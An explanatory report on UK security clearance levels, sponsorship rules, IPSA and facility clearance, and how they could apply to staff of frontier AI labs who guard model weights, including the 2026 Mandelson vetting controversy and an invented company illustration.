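# Government sponsorship of UK security clearances for employees of private AI companies

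## What do the UK vetting levels check, and what does each allow?

A UK security clearance is a formal decision that a named person may hold a post with access to sensitive government information, sites or equipment. The background checks for this decision are called national security vetting, and UK Security Vetting (UKSV), a body within the Cabinet Office, carries out most of them. People cannot apply for themselves, so a sponsor, usually the employer's human resources officer or security controller, must start the application and confirm that the post requires a clearance.

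The UK vetting system developed around civil servants, the armed forces and government contractors, so companies that build advanced AI fit it awkwardly. Some of their employees handle things that a hostile state would like to steal, yet many of those employees do no government work. Whether a government body could or should sponsor them depends on the system's rules, which set different checks and allow different access at each level of clearance.

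### Frontier labs and model weights

A frontier lab is a company, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights. A computer produces the model's answers by loading the weights and running a user's text through them. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the lab's permission and without the restrictions the lab places on its own service. The lab may not notice a theft, because it still has its copy.

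In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, from public release because the company considered it too powerful. Withholding a model protects the public only while its weights stay where they are. A weight custodian is an employee whose access would allow them to copy the weights or authorise their release.

All three companies have offices in London, where Google DeepMind also has its headquarters. Few staff numbers for 2026 have been published. In April, the journalist Shehadi reported in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that Anthropic would open offices around King's Cross for 800 employees and that OpenAI would double its London staff from 200. The Anthropic figure is office capacity, not headcount. Shehadi gives no headcount for Google DeepMind, but Google's new King's Cross headquarters was due to open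 that summer. If both expansions go ahead in full, Anthropic and OpenAI would have about 1,200 places in London, and weight custodians would presumably fill only a small share.

### What OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET mean

The clearance a person needs for access to information depends on how that information is classified. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), officials place information in one of three tiers according to how much damage its compromise would do and what kind of attacker is likely to want it.

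Most government information is OFFICIAL. Its loss would normally do moderate damage at worst, such as a short-term chill in relations with a friendly country. Officials can mark more delicate items "-SENSITIVE", which means they need more careful handling but stay in the same tier. The compromise of SECRET information could threaten someone's life or seriously damage the country's security, foreign relations or financial stability. The Cabinet Office expects capable states and some organised criminals to try to obtain it. TOP SECRET covers exceptionally sensitive information that directly supports the national security of the UK or its allies. The policy's examples of the harm its compromise could cause include loss of life, exceptionally grave damage to the armed forces and a direct threat to the country's internal stability. The Cabinet Office assumes that advanced hostile states will spend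 heavily over long periods to obtain it.

The economic examples are the easiest to apply to an AI company. At OFFICIAL, the example is moderate, short-term damage to commercial and financial interests. At SECRET, it is serious damage to the safety, security or prosperity of the UK or a friendly nation, and at TOP SECRET, it is long-term damage to the UK economy. The theft of a leading model's weights would plausibly rank above OFFICIAL, though the exact level is debatable.

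But the scale does not apply to them. The policy covers information that people create, handle or send as part of their work for the government, along with assets that others entrust to the government. A lab that trains a model for its own customers is not working for the government or entrusting the model to it, so the weights carry no classification, however much harm a theft would cause. If the lab lent a copy to a government body, that copy would presumably fall under the policy, but the one on the lab's own servers would still be a private company's property.

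Access to information classified as OFFICIAL needs no clearance, only a pre-employment check called the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) or an equivalent. Regular or uncontrolled access to SECRET information needs a Security Check (SC), and the same access to TOP SECRET information needs Developed Vetting (DV).

### The levels one by one

UKSV lists five main levels of clearance: the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Level 1B, SC and DV. SC and DV also have enhanced versions. The Accreditation Check is for people who need unescorted access to the secure areas of airports, and for a few other aviation security jobs, so it isn't relevant to AI companies. The table covers the other levels as described in *National security vetting*, the guidance on clearance levels that UKSV last updated on 23 September 2024. A Facility Security Clearance (FSC), formerly called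 List X, is approval for a company site to hold material classified SECRET or above.

| Level | Checks | Access | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS (not a clearance) | Identity; right to work in the UK; employment history; unspent convictions | OFFICIAL; in exceptional cases, supervised access to SECRET with written authorisation | No period given |
| CTC and Level 1B | BPSS, plus a security questionnaire; the employer's or department's records; spent and unspent convictions; Security Service (MI5) records; an interview if concerns remain or MI5 recommends one | Posts close to public figures at particular risk from terrorists; material of value to terrorists; unescorted entry to certain sites at risk of attack | After 10 years; 5 for contractors without an FSC |
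| SC | As for CTC, plus a credit reference check; a financial questionnaire if money concerns remain; an interview only exceptionally | Long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | After 10 years; 7 for contractors without an FSC |
| Enhanced SC | As for SC, plus financial and internet questionnaires; a full review of finances; a detailed interview | Regular uncontrolled access up to SECRET; occasional controlled access to TOP SECRET; agreed roles only | No period given |
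| DV | As for SC, but with a fuller questionnaire, a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | Frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material; frequent and uncontrolled access to the most sensitive nuclear material | After 7 years, for contractors without an FSC too if they have effective ongoing security measures |
| Enhanced DV | Much as for DV, with added questions on family and travel and an interview with the applicant's supervisor | A very small number of agreed posts that need more assurance than DV gives | No period given |

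CTC deals with terrorism and is not a weaker form of SC. *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017), an earlier Cabinet Office guide to the whole system, states that CTC "is not designed to manage access to sensitive information". An engineer with a CTC could perhaps walk unescorted around a protected site, but the clearance would not help them get access to a SECRET report. UKSV introduced Level 1B on 31 October 2022 as part of a wider reform of vetting, and lists the same posts, checks and review period for it as for CTC.

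SC adds a credit reference check to the Security Service check and criminal records search already done at CTC, because unpaid bills, heavy debts or unexplained spending can point to poor judgement or a risk of bribery. SC covers people who read SECRET papers every day, but also those who will know enough to piece together a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, those who could not progress in their careers without SECRET access, and those who need certain classified material from another country. Another ground, which matters most for custodians of model weights, covers people who have no such access but could cause the same degree of damage. DV has a similar ground.

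Much of an SC check takes place without the applicant present, but DV is far more personal. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the guidance for applicants from UK Security Vetting (UKSV), describes a DV interview that usually lasts about three hours and covers every aspect of the applicant's life, including family background, any past drug use, finances, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. The interviewer looks for anything that would leave the applicant open to bribery or blackmail. Trained investigators then speak to referees. When UKSV interviews a CTC or SC applicant, the conversation usually covers one area of concern, though it can widen.

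The enhanced levels are unlikely to be of much use to an AI company, so its realistic options are CTC, SC and DV. UKSV reserves enhanced SC for posts with access to SECRET codeword material (material open only to people on a restricted list), posts that use certain designated information systems, and some overseas posts that face a significant espionage threat. Only a handful of sponsors can request enhanced DV, and they need prior agreement from UKSV and the Cabinet Office.

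### BPSS is the employer's job

UKSV tells applicants that BPSS is not a national security clearance, although people often call it one, and that UKSV does not carry out the check. The employer carries it out and must finish before vetting at CTC or above can go ahead.

For the baseline check, the employer confirms a person's identity, right to work in the UK and employment history, and whether they have unspent convictions, which are those the law still requires them to disclose. The current version is 7.0, the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024). Version 6.0, which the Cabinet Office introduced in May 2018, required at least three years of employment history and an account of any single period of six months or more abroad.

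None of these checks needs a government sponsor. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises businesses on protective security, publishes *Employment Screening*, a guide for employers that describes the same types of checks and leaves out only the advice and support specific to government. The Cabinet Office's 2017 guide called BPSS best practice in recruitment and recorded that official advisers recommended similar measures across the national infrastructure. A frontier lab could already run these checks on every new London employee and on existing staff who move into sensitive jobs.

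A BPSS check would give the lab assurance for its own purposes, but passing it would not give anyone access to government documents. Access to OFFICIAL information comes from working with the government, and BPSS is only a condition of it. Someone with a genuine passport, a clean record and an honest CV would pass even if a foreign intelligence service had recruited them the year before. The check also would not reveal spent convictions, which the law allows officials to consider for national security purposes and which vetting from CTC upwards includes.

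In 2017, a BPSS check could allow "occasional" access to SECRET assets. Now that access must be exceptional and supervised, and a security team must authorise it in writing.

### Shorter reviews for companies without site clearance

At a review, the clearance holder fills in the security questionnaire again, and officials may check the answers against up-to-date records. Cabinet Office policy requires a review after ten years for most people with a CTC or SC. Contractors whose company has no Facility Security Clearance need one after five years for CTC and Level 1B, and after seven for SC.

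An AI company with no cleared site would fall into the shorter, seven-year review cycle if the government treated its staff as contractors. If one of its engineers and an engineer at a defence manufacturer with a cleared site both received SC in January 2027, the AI engineer would be due for review by January 2034 and the manufacturer's engineer by January 2037. UKSV gives no explicit reason for the difference, but it says that a risk owner, the official body that answers for the risk, may shorten clearances for groups such as sub-contractors to make up for weaker day-to-day oversight. The shorter default probably exists for the same reason.

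DV clearances can last up to seven years for everyone, but for contractors without a Facility Security Clearance, this limit applies only where effective ongoing personnel security measures are in place. An AI company without one that wanted DV for its staff would therefore have to show that it monitors them between reviews. The DV renewal repeats the original checks, though officials may skip the interviews with referees. All these periods are maximums, and the risk owner can call a review at any time.

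### Whether the levels have changed since September 2024

The set of vetting levels changes over time. In 2017 the Cabinet Office described three levels: CTC, SC and DV. The Accreditation Check became a clearance in January 2022, and Level 1B followed that October. A lab planning around the 2024 list has reason to check that it is still current.

The published vetting guidance appears to be current. The edit history of UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2020), the parent page of the list, ends on 23 September 2024, and a copy from April 2026 still carried that date. In a parliamentary question in late August 2026 (UK Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026), the Conservative MP Mike Wood still cited the DV guidance for applicants by its September 2024 date. BPSS seems equally settled, as the Cabinet Office's *Government baseline personnel security standard* page still offered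 Version 7.0 in September 2026. UKSV did change its computer systems in the meantime, moving all its vetting data off the old platform, according to Markson's *UK Security Vetting hits new modernisation milestone with move to cloud* (2025).

After a political controversy over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, the Prime Minister commissioned a short review of the lessons for the whole vetting system. Sir Adrian Fulford chairs the review, which the government announced to Parliament on 20 April 2026. The government published the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) on 1 June. In a written answer of 28 May, which Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces, the minister Dan Jarvis said that Fulford would report to the Cabinet Secretary and the Security Minister, and that a summary of his findings and recommendations would follow "in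 due course". A company planning a vetting programme around the present levels should read that summary first.

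## Why must a sponsor apply, and who makes the decision?

An engineer at a frontier lab cannot apply for a security clearance on her own. UK Security Vetting accepts applications only from people who hold a sponsor account on its online portal, and it returns any application with a missing or incorrect sponsor. Officials joining a government department also need a sponsor, so the requirement is not specific to AI companies.

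### Reasons for the rule

UKSV states the rule without defending it, but the reasons are fairly clear from what it asks of sponsors and clearance holders.

A clearance is tied to a post as much as to a person. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) tells holders that they were vetted because their role involves sensitive information or assets, or puts them in a position of trust. Applicants are badly placed to vouch for that because they have an interest in the answer, so the sponsor does it instead. UKSV's *How to use the NSVS Portal as a Sponsor* lists identifying the need for vetting and a suitable level as the sponsor's first duty (NSVS is the computer system that handles applications).

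Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. Parallel Parliament's *Senior Civil Servants* (2026) reproduces a written answer of 29 April in which the minister Dan Jarvis said the employing department "ultimately owns the risk" of an appointment. UKSV looks for warning signs in a person's background, but it does not run the department whose secrets are at stake. If people could apply without a sponsor, nobody would be able to weigh UKSV's findings against the demands of the job.

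The checks also go out of date. UKSV calls vetting a snapshot and warns that it cannot guarantee anyone's future reliability. A person who passes may later fall deep into debt, and someone at work has to notice and report it.

A frontier lab knows which of its staff can copy the model weights, and its managers could monitor them for years, but it cannot accept a risk on the government's behalf. The weights belong to the company, so unless a department has a stake in the post, no official has a reason to make the clearance decision, which is a bigger problem for a lab than the paperwork.

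### One application from start to finish

Suppose a government department hires a lab to help build a SECRET system, and one of the lab's engineers will work on it every day. An official in the department concludes that she needs SC and agrees to sponsor her.

A first-time sponsor needs an account. He takes the request to his Departmental Security Authority (DSA), which handles security for the department. The DSA either refuses and gives a reason or sends him a registration form. It checks the completed form and passes it to UKSV, which normally sets up the account within five working days. At a contractor with a Facility Security Clearance, the Site Security Controller does the DSA's part. This approval covers only the sponsor, and the engineer has not yet been assessed.

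The lab, as the employer, then carries out the BPSS check. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) also makes the sponsor responsible for verifying most of the same details, so the official would presumably have to inspect the lab's evidence or see the engineer's documents himself. UKSV's *Security Clearance*, a short guide to avoiding delays, lists carelessness at this stage as a typical problem, along with incomplete addresses and incorrect capitalisation.

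The sponsor must also tell UKSV about anything of security interest in the personnel records of the applicant's current employer. A past warning for copying code to a personal laptop would plausibly count. A department can meet this requirement for a lab's engineer only if the lab searches its files and reports what it finds.

The official then creates an account for the engineer on the portal. The system checks whether she already holds a clearance or has an application under way, because moving or sharing an existing clearance may be enough. He completes the sponsor's section, which she cannot see, and she completes the security questionnaire. If they miss the deadline, which varies between organisations, the system cancels the application and they have to start again.

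Once both parts are in, UKSV looks for missing information and begins the checks for SC. It will not proceed while the police are investigating the applicant or have some other unresolved matter with her, or while she is too ill to take part. The sponsor can withdraw the application at any point. The engineer therefore depends on the department's continued interest, and if the project ended halfway through, her application would probably end too.

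UKSV makes a recommendation, and the department decides. According to Jarvis, senior officials responsible for personnel security consider the vetting outcome alongside the requirements of the post and the organisation's appetite for risk. He was answering a question about civil servants and referred to the "employing department". An engineer employed by a private lab doesn't have one, so the department that owns the SECRET system would presumably take that role.

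A department can refuse a DV clearance or award it outright, with aftercare, or with caveats or restrictions. A refusal can lead to a review. The MP Mike Wood listed these outcomes from UKSV's guidance for applicants in a question to which UK Parliament published an answer in September 2026.

### The Mandelson case

UKSV's recommendation and the department's decision are separate steps, though they are easy to confuse. On 15 April 2026 officials told Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, that UKSV had recommended against giving Peter Mandelson DV and that the Foreign Office had granted it anyway. Starmer was surprised that a department could do this, according to Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns*.

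Starmer chose Mandelson, a Labour peer, as ambassador to the United States on 18 December 2024. The government announced the appointment on 20 December, and vetting began on the 23rd. Starmer later told MPs, in a statement reproduced by Westminster Brief, that this was the usual order for a direct ministerial appointment, in which a minister picks the person. The checks had to finish before Mandelson took up the post.

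UKSV reported in late January 2025. Elliott, in *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role*, put the Foreign Office's decision within a 48-hour period. In a Commons exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026), the Conservative MP David Reed dated the override to 29 January, and Starmer did not contest the date in his reply.

UKSV's reasons are not public. In May 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, complained that the government had withheld the vetting file. In September a Foreign Office minister declined to tell Wood which of the possible outcomes applied, because the government does not comment on individual personnel matters.

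Officials and MPs have argued about whether the Foreign Office behaved properly. Darren Jones, a senior minister, told the Commons that three of the most senior officials involved agreed that due process had been followed. One of them was Olly Robbins, who was the top civil servant at the Foreign Office when it granted the clearance and lost his job over the vetting. The Foreign Affairs Committee reached the opposite conclusion in July 2026, after months of taking evidence. It found no audit trail for the decisions behind the appointment and no evidence of what measures the Foreign Office had used to manage the risk. Without a record of the reasoning, outsiders can hardly judge whether the decision was defensible. Both sides seem to accept that the Foreign Office had the power to grant the clearance, but they disagree about how it used that power.

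The Intelligence and Security Committee said that overruling security advice "to suit some other objective is not acceptable", according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*. The committee added that it had raised the same failing with the previous government over other matters.

How often departments overrule UKSV is unknown. Elliott described outright refusals as rare and overrides as rarer still. When an MP asked how many overrides there had been in the past five years, Jarvis did not give a figure. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026), was that UKSV provides a service to customers and that the department remains accountable for appointments.

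The Foreign Office's personnel security team also considers aftercare as an alternative to refusal, according to official correspondence from the department described by Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. This lets the department recruit or keep people who would otherwise fail vetting. But the practice is for permanent staff, which an engineer on loan from a lab would not be. A department has less reason to manage a risky contractor when it can ask the company to send somebody else.

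### The 2026 review and who decides now

In March 2026, before the override became public, ministers announced that they would examine the national security vetting system and the lessons of Mandelson's DV (Cabinet Office, *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*). The Fulford review appears to have taken over this work. Jarvis confirmed that it would include cases in which departments had set aside UKSV's recommendations.

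Ministers suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV on 17 April, without waiting for the Fulford review. They later extended the suspension to every department until the review is complete. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026) gives the fullest account. It summarises a letter that the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, sent to a Commons committee on 8 May.

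For now, a department cannot grant a clearance that UKSV has advised against. It can presumably still refuse someone UKSV has recommended, since a refusal lets nobody new into a sensitive post. Departments therefore have less freedom to judge the risk, but they remain accountable for the people they appoint. Jarvis made this accountability clear in his answers of 29 April, although he gave them before Romeo's letter.

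Ministers also now require politically appointed ambassadors to pass vetting before the government announces them. The Foreign Affairs Committee wants the same rule for all public appointments. Neither rule would apply directly to a lab's employees, but the same reasoning would. Officials find it harder to refuse someone who has already started work, so a lab would put pressure on them if it assigned an engineer to a project before her clearance came through.

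In the letter, Romeo expected the review to take about two months, but Fulford's findings are late. On 16 October, the Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its *Mandelson report* (2026) that the government had not answered its recommendations on vetting and was deferring to Fulford's report. The chair, Emily Thornberry, wrote that she did not understand the delay and asked for a publication date. The suspension of overrides presumably stands until the findings are published.

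On 26 November the government released more papers from the case in the Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026). LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting* quotes a released email from Ian Collard, then the Foreign Office's head of security. He wrote that vetting mostly looks at a person's close contacts in recent years and is not meant to be a "retrospective on someone's whole life" in every area. Collard was defending his own department's handling of the case, and he suggested UKSV could explain the matter better. Jarvis responded to the release by promising a stronger policy on conflicts of interest in appointments.

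Fulford's answer on overrides could matter a good deal to a lab. Few companies can train frontier models, so a department that needed a particular researcher might be tempted to accept a risk that UKSV advised against. The researcher might be cleared if ministers restore departments' discretion to override that advice, but UKSV's advice would in effect be final if they make the suspension permanent.

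A lab will probably learn little about why one of its staff failed vetting. In the April debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026), Starmer accepted that the detail people disclose in vetting needs protection, but insisted that ministers could see UKSV's recommendation. The Labour MP Jayne Kirkham complained that the Foreign Office had passed on the outcome but not the conclusions behind it. If a Prime Minister was told no more than that, a private employer is unlikely to be told more.

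### Duties while the clearance lasts

Once the department has granted the clearance, aftercare begins, which is the monitoring between formal reviews. The holder and the people she works with do most of this work.

Anyone with a CTC or above must report a change of name or nationality, a new partner, a divorce and most dealings with the police, such as an arrest or a caution. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) defines a partner as anyone with whom the holder has an enduring romantic or sexual relationship, whether or not they live together. Holders of SC or DV must also report significant changes in their finances, such as a bankruptcy or a large inheritance. UKSV's examples don't include a large payout from selling company shares, but an engineer who received one would be wise to report it. DV holders must also report a new lodger or housemate.

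Holders of DV and the enhanced clearances complete a security appraisal form every year, and their supervisor fills in part of it. Departments can require the same of SC holders in particular cases. If the form does not arrive after reasonable reminders, UKSV expects the department to act, if necessary by suspending the clearance or letting it lapse. Companies also have some discretion, but UKSV asks them to agree the approach with the relevant department.

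These duties would be unfamiliar to a lab. A research manager would have to judge each year whether a colleague was still suitable to hold DV, and raise any concerns about their behaviour with security staff. UKSV says that line managers are not vetting officers, but it expects them to watch for careless or inappropriate conduct and to talk to their staff about security throughout the year. Clearance holders also have to keep their clearance level off social media, including professional profiles.

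A local security officer usually reports concerns about a clearance holder to UKSV in an aftercare incident report, although anyone with concerns can file one. Sponsors can do so through the portal. In the earlier example, the sponsor works in a government department and the engineer works in the lab's office, so the person with the portal account would rarely see her. The department and the lab would need a clear agreement about who reports concerns to whom, and how quickly.

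### Changing employer, or no longer needing the clearance

When a clearance holder leaves her job, the sponsor notifies UKSV and the clearance must lapse, so she cannot keep it for a future job. If her new post also requires clearance, the new employer's sponsor asks UKSV to transfer it at the same level or a lower one. That sponsor must first check its current status, then supply details such as the old case number, the expiry date and the date she left. UKSV decides whether the clearance is eligible for transfer.

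UKSV's examples of transfers are an official moving between departments, a member of the armed forces joining another service, the Ministry of Defence or the defence industry, and an employee moving between defence contractors. In each case the new employer is either part of the government or likely to work for it. A lab with no government work has no obvious way to request a transfer. If it hired an intelligence analyst with DV, the analyst would probably lose the clearance.

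Unlike a transferred clearance, a shared clearance stays where it is. Sponsors can ask to share a clearance when someone works for one organisation but is under contract to another department, or serves in the military reserves. If a second department wanted the engineer's help while she was still on the first project, sharing would probably spare her another full application.

A clearance holder may also come to need less access while staying in the same job. If she no longer needs DV, her sponsor can ask UKSV to extract the SC clearance contained in it, which she then keeps with a later expiry date. If her government work stops, there is no longer a case for her to hold any clearance, even if she still has access to the lab's most valuable model weights.

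## Can an AI company sponsor its own staff?

A company can sponsor its own staff for vetting if the government has approved it as a sponsor, and that approval depends on the company having defence work. The approved status, Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), gives the company's security staff their own accounts on UKSV's portal, so they can start applications without asking an official each time. They may do so only for posts that need clearance, a need the rules tie to classified contracts. A frontier lab with IPSA status therefore probably could not use it to vet an employee who safeguards model weights but does no government work.

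### Three routes to a sponsor

A company with classified work can get its staff vetted without any special status, because the contracting authority (the government body or approved supplier that places the contract) can sponsor them. In a written answer of 20 April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), the defence minister Louise Sandher-Jones said that if a bid or contract calls for access to sensitive material, the project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) is responsible for starting the vetting.

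Under Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), a company sponsors its own staff for clearance. IPSA alone suits a contractor whose staff need clearance but see the classified material somewhere else, such as a government building. A company that has to keep SECRET material in its own offices needs both IPSA and a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) for the site.

| Route | Who starts the application | What the company needs | Where its staff can handle SECRET material |
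|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting authority | An official or an approved supplier | Classified work, or in some cases a bid for it | Government premises or another company's cleared site |
| IPSA alone | The company | A defence contract; 20 vetted people, or a forecast of 20; British people in key posts | Government premises or another company's cleared site |
| FSC with IPSA | The company | A SECRET contract with work or material on site; a sponsor for the site; a board at least half British and UK-resident | Its own cleared site as well |

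An approved supplier can also sponsor people it does not employ. If a lab joined a defence project as a subcontractor, a defence manufacturer with IPSA status could sponsor the lab's engineers, and would be responsible for their aftercare until the clearances lapsed or moved to another sponsor. The lab might then deal mostly with the manufacturer's security office rather than the government.

The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), a team in the MOD, runs IPSA and handles site clearance (FSC) for defence contracts. By February 2025 it had approved 277 companies for IPSA, and more than 700 sites had an FSC, according to the Government Security Centres' annual review (2025). Each FSC covers a single site, so one large manufacturer may hold several.

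### What IPSA requires

The UK Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) lists the criteria a company must meet to sponsor its own staff. The company must be registered at Companies House and run its vetting operations from the UK. It needs a legitimate reason to supply vetted staff for classified contracts, and an existing contract with the MOD, with a company in the MOD's supply chain, or with an equivalent foreign or international body such as NATO. Read literally, the contract requirement excludes a lab whose only classified customer is a civil department, which would have to sponsor the lab's staff itself.

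The company must also have at least 20 people with clearances, or forecast that it will reach 20 within three years of meeting the standards of the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC). In its *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide*, ISAC tells companies to base their forecasts on the clearances they need to support government contracts, so a lab could not reach the threshold by adding employees it would simply like to have vetted. ISAC looks into companies whose forecasts are repeatedly too high.

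At least one director must be a British national living in the UK. A board member must take responsibility for personnel security, and an employee must serve as personnel security controller and manage vetting day to day. Both must be British and hold at least SC. Dual nationals count as British for these roles. Since the company cannot sponsor anyone until it has these people in place, the contracting authority sponsors their first clearances. ISAC can also sponsor the controller and a deputy.

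ISAC examines how the company looks after vetted staff, and expects written policies and evidence that the company follows them. The company keeps a register of the reason for each clearance, assesses which roles carry the greatest insider risk, and decides which behaviour it will monitor and how it will respond. It also needs policies on overseas travel and discipline. ISAC does not publish its scoring criteria. Approved companies send in figures every year and go through a fuller assessment every three years.

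The policy describes the status as "a privilege and not a right". The government can withdraw it at any time, and a company that loses it or fails to get it has no right of appeal. Its staff may still be able to get clearances through the contracting authority.

These criteria date from May 2021, and the government does not appear to have published a later edition. The MOD's site-clearance policy, revised in March 2024, still linked to the May 2021 text. In October 2024 the ministry withdrew a separate 2021 notice about IPSA. GovDiff, which tracks changes to government web pages, gives the reason as "superseded by existing policy" in *Industry Security Notices (ISNs)* (2025). The withdrawal seems to have been only administrative, because ISAC's page still listed IPSA among its responsibilities in April 2026.

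### What site clearance requires

A company cannot apply for an FSC on its own initiative. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page, updated in April 2026, states that an FSC is "not available on request". A contracting authority has to sponsor the site, just as a person needs a sponsor for individual clearance. The authority can be a UK department or agency, a foreign government that has a security agreement with the UK, or a body such as NATO. A company that already has an FSC can also sponsor a subcontractor's site if the original government customer agrees.

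The contract must be at SECRET or above, or at CONFIDENTIAL or above if the material is foreign. It must also require the company to do the work on its own premises or keep classified information there. A lab whose engineers spent every day in an MOD building would not meet the second condition.

The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023) has a stricter board rule than IPSA. At least half of the directors, or half of a UK management board, must be British nationals who legally live in the UK. If the directors are split evenly between British and non-British nationals, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The MOD may insist on a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold particularly large quantities of classified material.

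ISAC checks the company and its directors with other organisations, and one of its advisers reviews the building, the management and the security procedures. The government charges nothing for this, but the company pays for any alterations. ISAC visits cleared sites every two years if they hold material up to SECRET, and every year if they hold TOP SECRET material. If ISAC refuses clearance, national security may prevent it from explaining why.

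Suppose a lab adapts its model for the MOD by training it further on SECRET reports. Under the policy, departments own the classified assets that suppliers generate under their contracts. The contracting authority's security aspects letter defines which parts of the work are classified, and it could plausibly include the adapted weights, since a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training. The lab would then need an FSC wherever it stored the weights, which might be a data centre far from its London office.

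The MOD notes that suppliers can use the same controls to guard their own technology, so a cleared site might also protect the lab's original weights. But this protection is a by-product of the contract, and the reason for the clearance ends when the work is over and the site no longer needs to hold classified material. The department then takes the material back and tells ISAC.

### How ISAC assesses foreign ownership

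The rules do not require British ownership, so having an American parent does not disqualify Google DeepMind or a UK subsidiary of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The MOD's test is whether a supplier is under foreign ownership, control or influence. That is the case when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the company's affairs in a way that may be contrary to the UK's national security. The power counts whether it is direct or indirect, and whether or not anyone has used it. ISAC considers several factors about the supplier, the foreign owner and the owner's government:

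- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer
- the type and sensitivity of the material the site will hold
- the nature and extent of the foreign control
- the share that a foreign government or other party owns or controls

An American lab would probably do well on the first two, because the US is a close ally, and badly on the last two, because the lab owns the whole subsidiary. The policy sets no weights or pass mark. ISAC makes a risk-based assessment and has to document its reasons.

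Foreign companies already do a lot of British defence work. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025) reports that General Dynamics, an American company, produces the Ajax armoured vehicle in South Wales. Its map of selected defence industry locations shows Palantir, an American software company, and Helsing, a German military AI company, in London. The map doesn't show which sites have clearance, but it is hard to believe that companies like these could all work for the MOD if foreign ownership disqualified them.

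The board rule is meant to stop a foreign parent from using its power, but its effect is limited because a parent that owns all the shares can normally replace the directors. That may be why companies must report any change to the board immediately, and why ISAC then repeats its checks. Companies must also report when a foreign investor reaches 5% of their stock, and when they appoint someone who is not British to a post that could influence who does classified work.

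It is less clear how the 5% rule applies to a lab that raises money through its parent. If an American lab sold a 10% stake to a Gulf investment fund, the share register of its UK subsidiary would not change. But the fund might gain some indirect influence, which the MOD's definition covers, so a careful subsidiary would tell ISAC about the sale.

### An illustration: 300 staff and 12 posts that need SC

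Alder UK, an invented company, is the London subsidiary of an American frontier lab and has 300 staff. The MOD has chosen it to build a tool that summarises SECRET reports. Twelve of its engineers need SC for the work, which the MOD would like them to do in Alder's office. Alder's four directors are a Briton who lives in London, a Briton who lives in San Francisco, and two Americans who live in California. Its head of security is American.

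| Test | Alder UK's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **IPSA** | | |
| Companies House registration; vetting run from the UK | Registered; security team in London | Met |
| Defence contract | With the MOD, once signed | Met on signature |
| 20 vetted people, or a forecast of 20 in three years | 12 engineers, a board contact, a controller and a deputy make 15 | Needs a credible forecast of 5 more |
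| One British director living in the UK | One | Met |
| British board contact and controller, both with SC | The London director could be the contact; the head of security cannot be the controller | Needs a new controller and two clearances |
| **Site clearance** | | |
| SECRET contract, with work or material on site | Yes | Met |
| Sponsor for the site | The MOD | Met |
| Half the board British and living in the UK | One director in four | Not met |
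| Acceptable foreign ownership | Wholly American-owned | ISAC decides |

The shortage of vetted people is the hardest to fix honestly. Alder would need a realistic prospect of more defence work, enough to put about one in 15 of its staff in cleared posts. If it had eight weight custodians, vetting them would take the total to 23, but they do no government work, so they do not belong in the forecast. Every company with site clearance must go through IPSA, but the policy has no exemption for a company that needs site clearance and has fewer than 20 vetted staff. ISAC presumably has some way of dealing with small sites.

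The board is easier to fix in theory. If the British director in San Francisco moved back to London, two of the four directors would qualify. The board would then be split evenly between British and American directors, so Alder would need a British chair with a casting vote. For the sake of 4% of the staff, its parent would have to accept that British directors could outvote its own executives on the subsidiary's board.

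Alder can avoid most of this by sending its engineers to work in an MOD building, with the MOD sponsoring all 12. It then needs neither IPSA nor site clearance, and its board can stay as it is. The engineers would be on the shorter review cycle for SC. The larger drawback is that SECRET reports could not go to the lab's ordinary servers, so the model would have to run on government computers, and the parent would have to let a copy of the weights leave its control. A lab that refused would have to change its board.

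If the customer were the Home Office, Alder would not meet IPSA's contract test, and the Home Office would have to sponsor the engineers. The Home Office could still arrange site clearance, because each department is responsible for approving its own suppliers' sites. The published policies are unclear about how that fits with the requirement for every cleared company to have IPSA.

### The problem of the first contract

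New suppliers complain that they cannot get clearance without a contract, but cannot find out about contracts without clearance. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), a summary of evidence a Commons committee heard on 4 March 2025, calls this a "catch-22". techUK, the technology industry's trade body, described vetting and clearances as "a practical barrier" in its submission to the government's review of defence industrial strategy.

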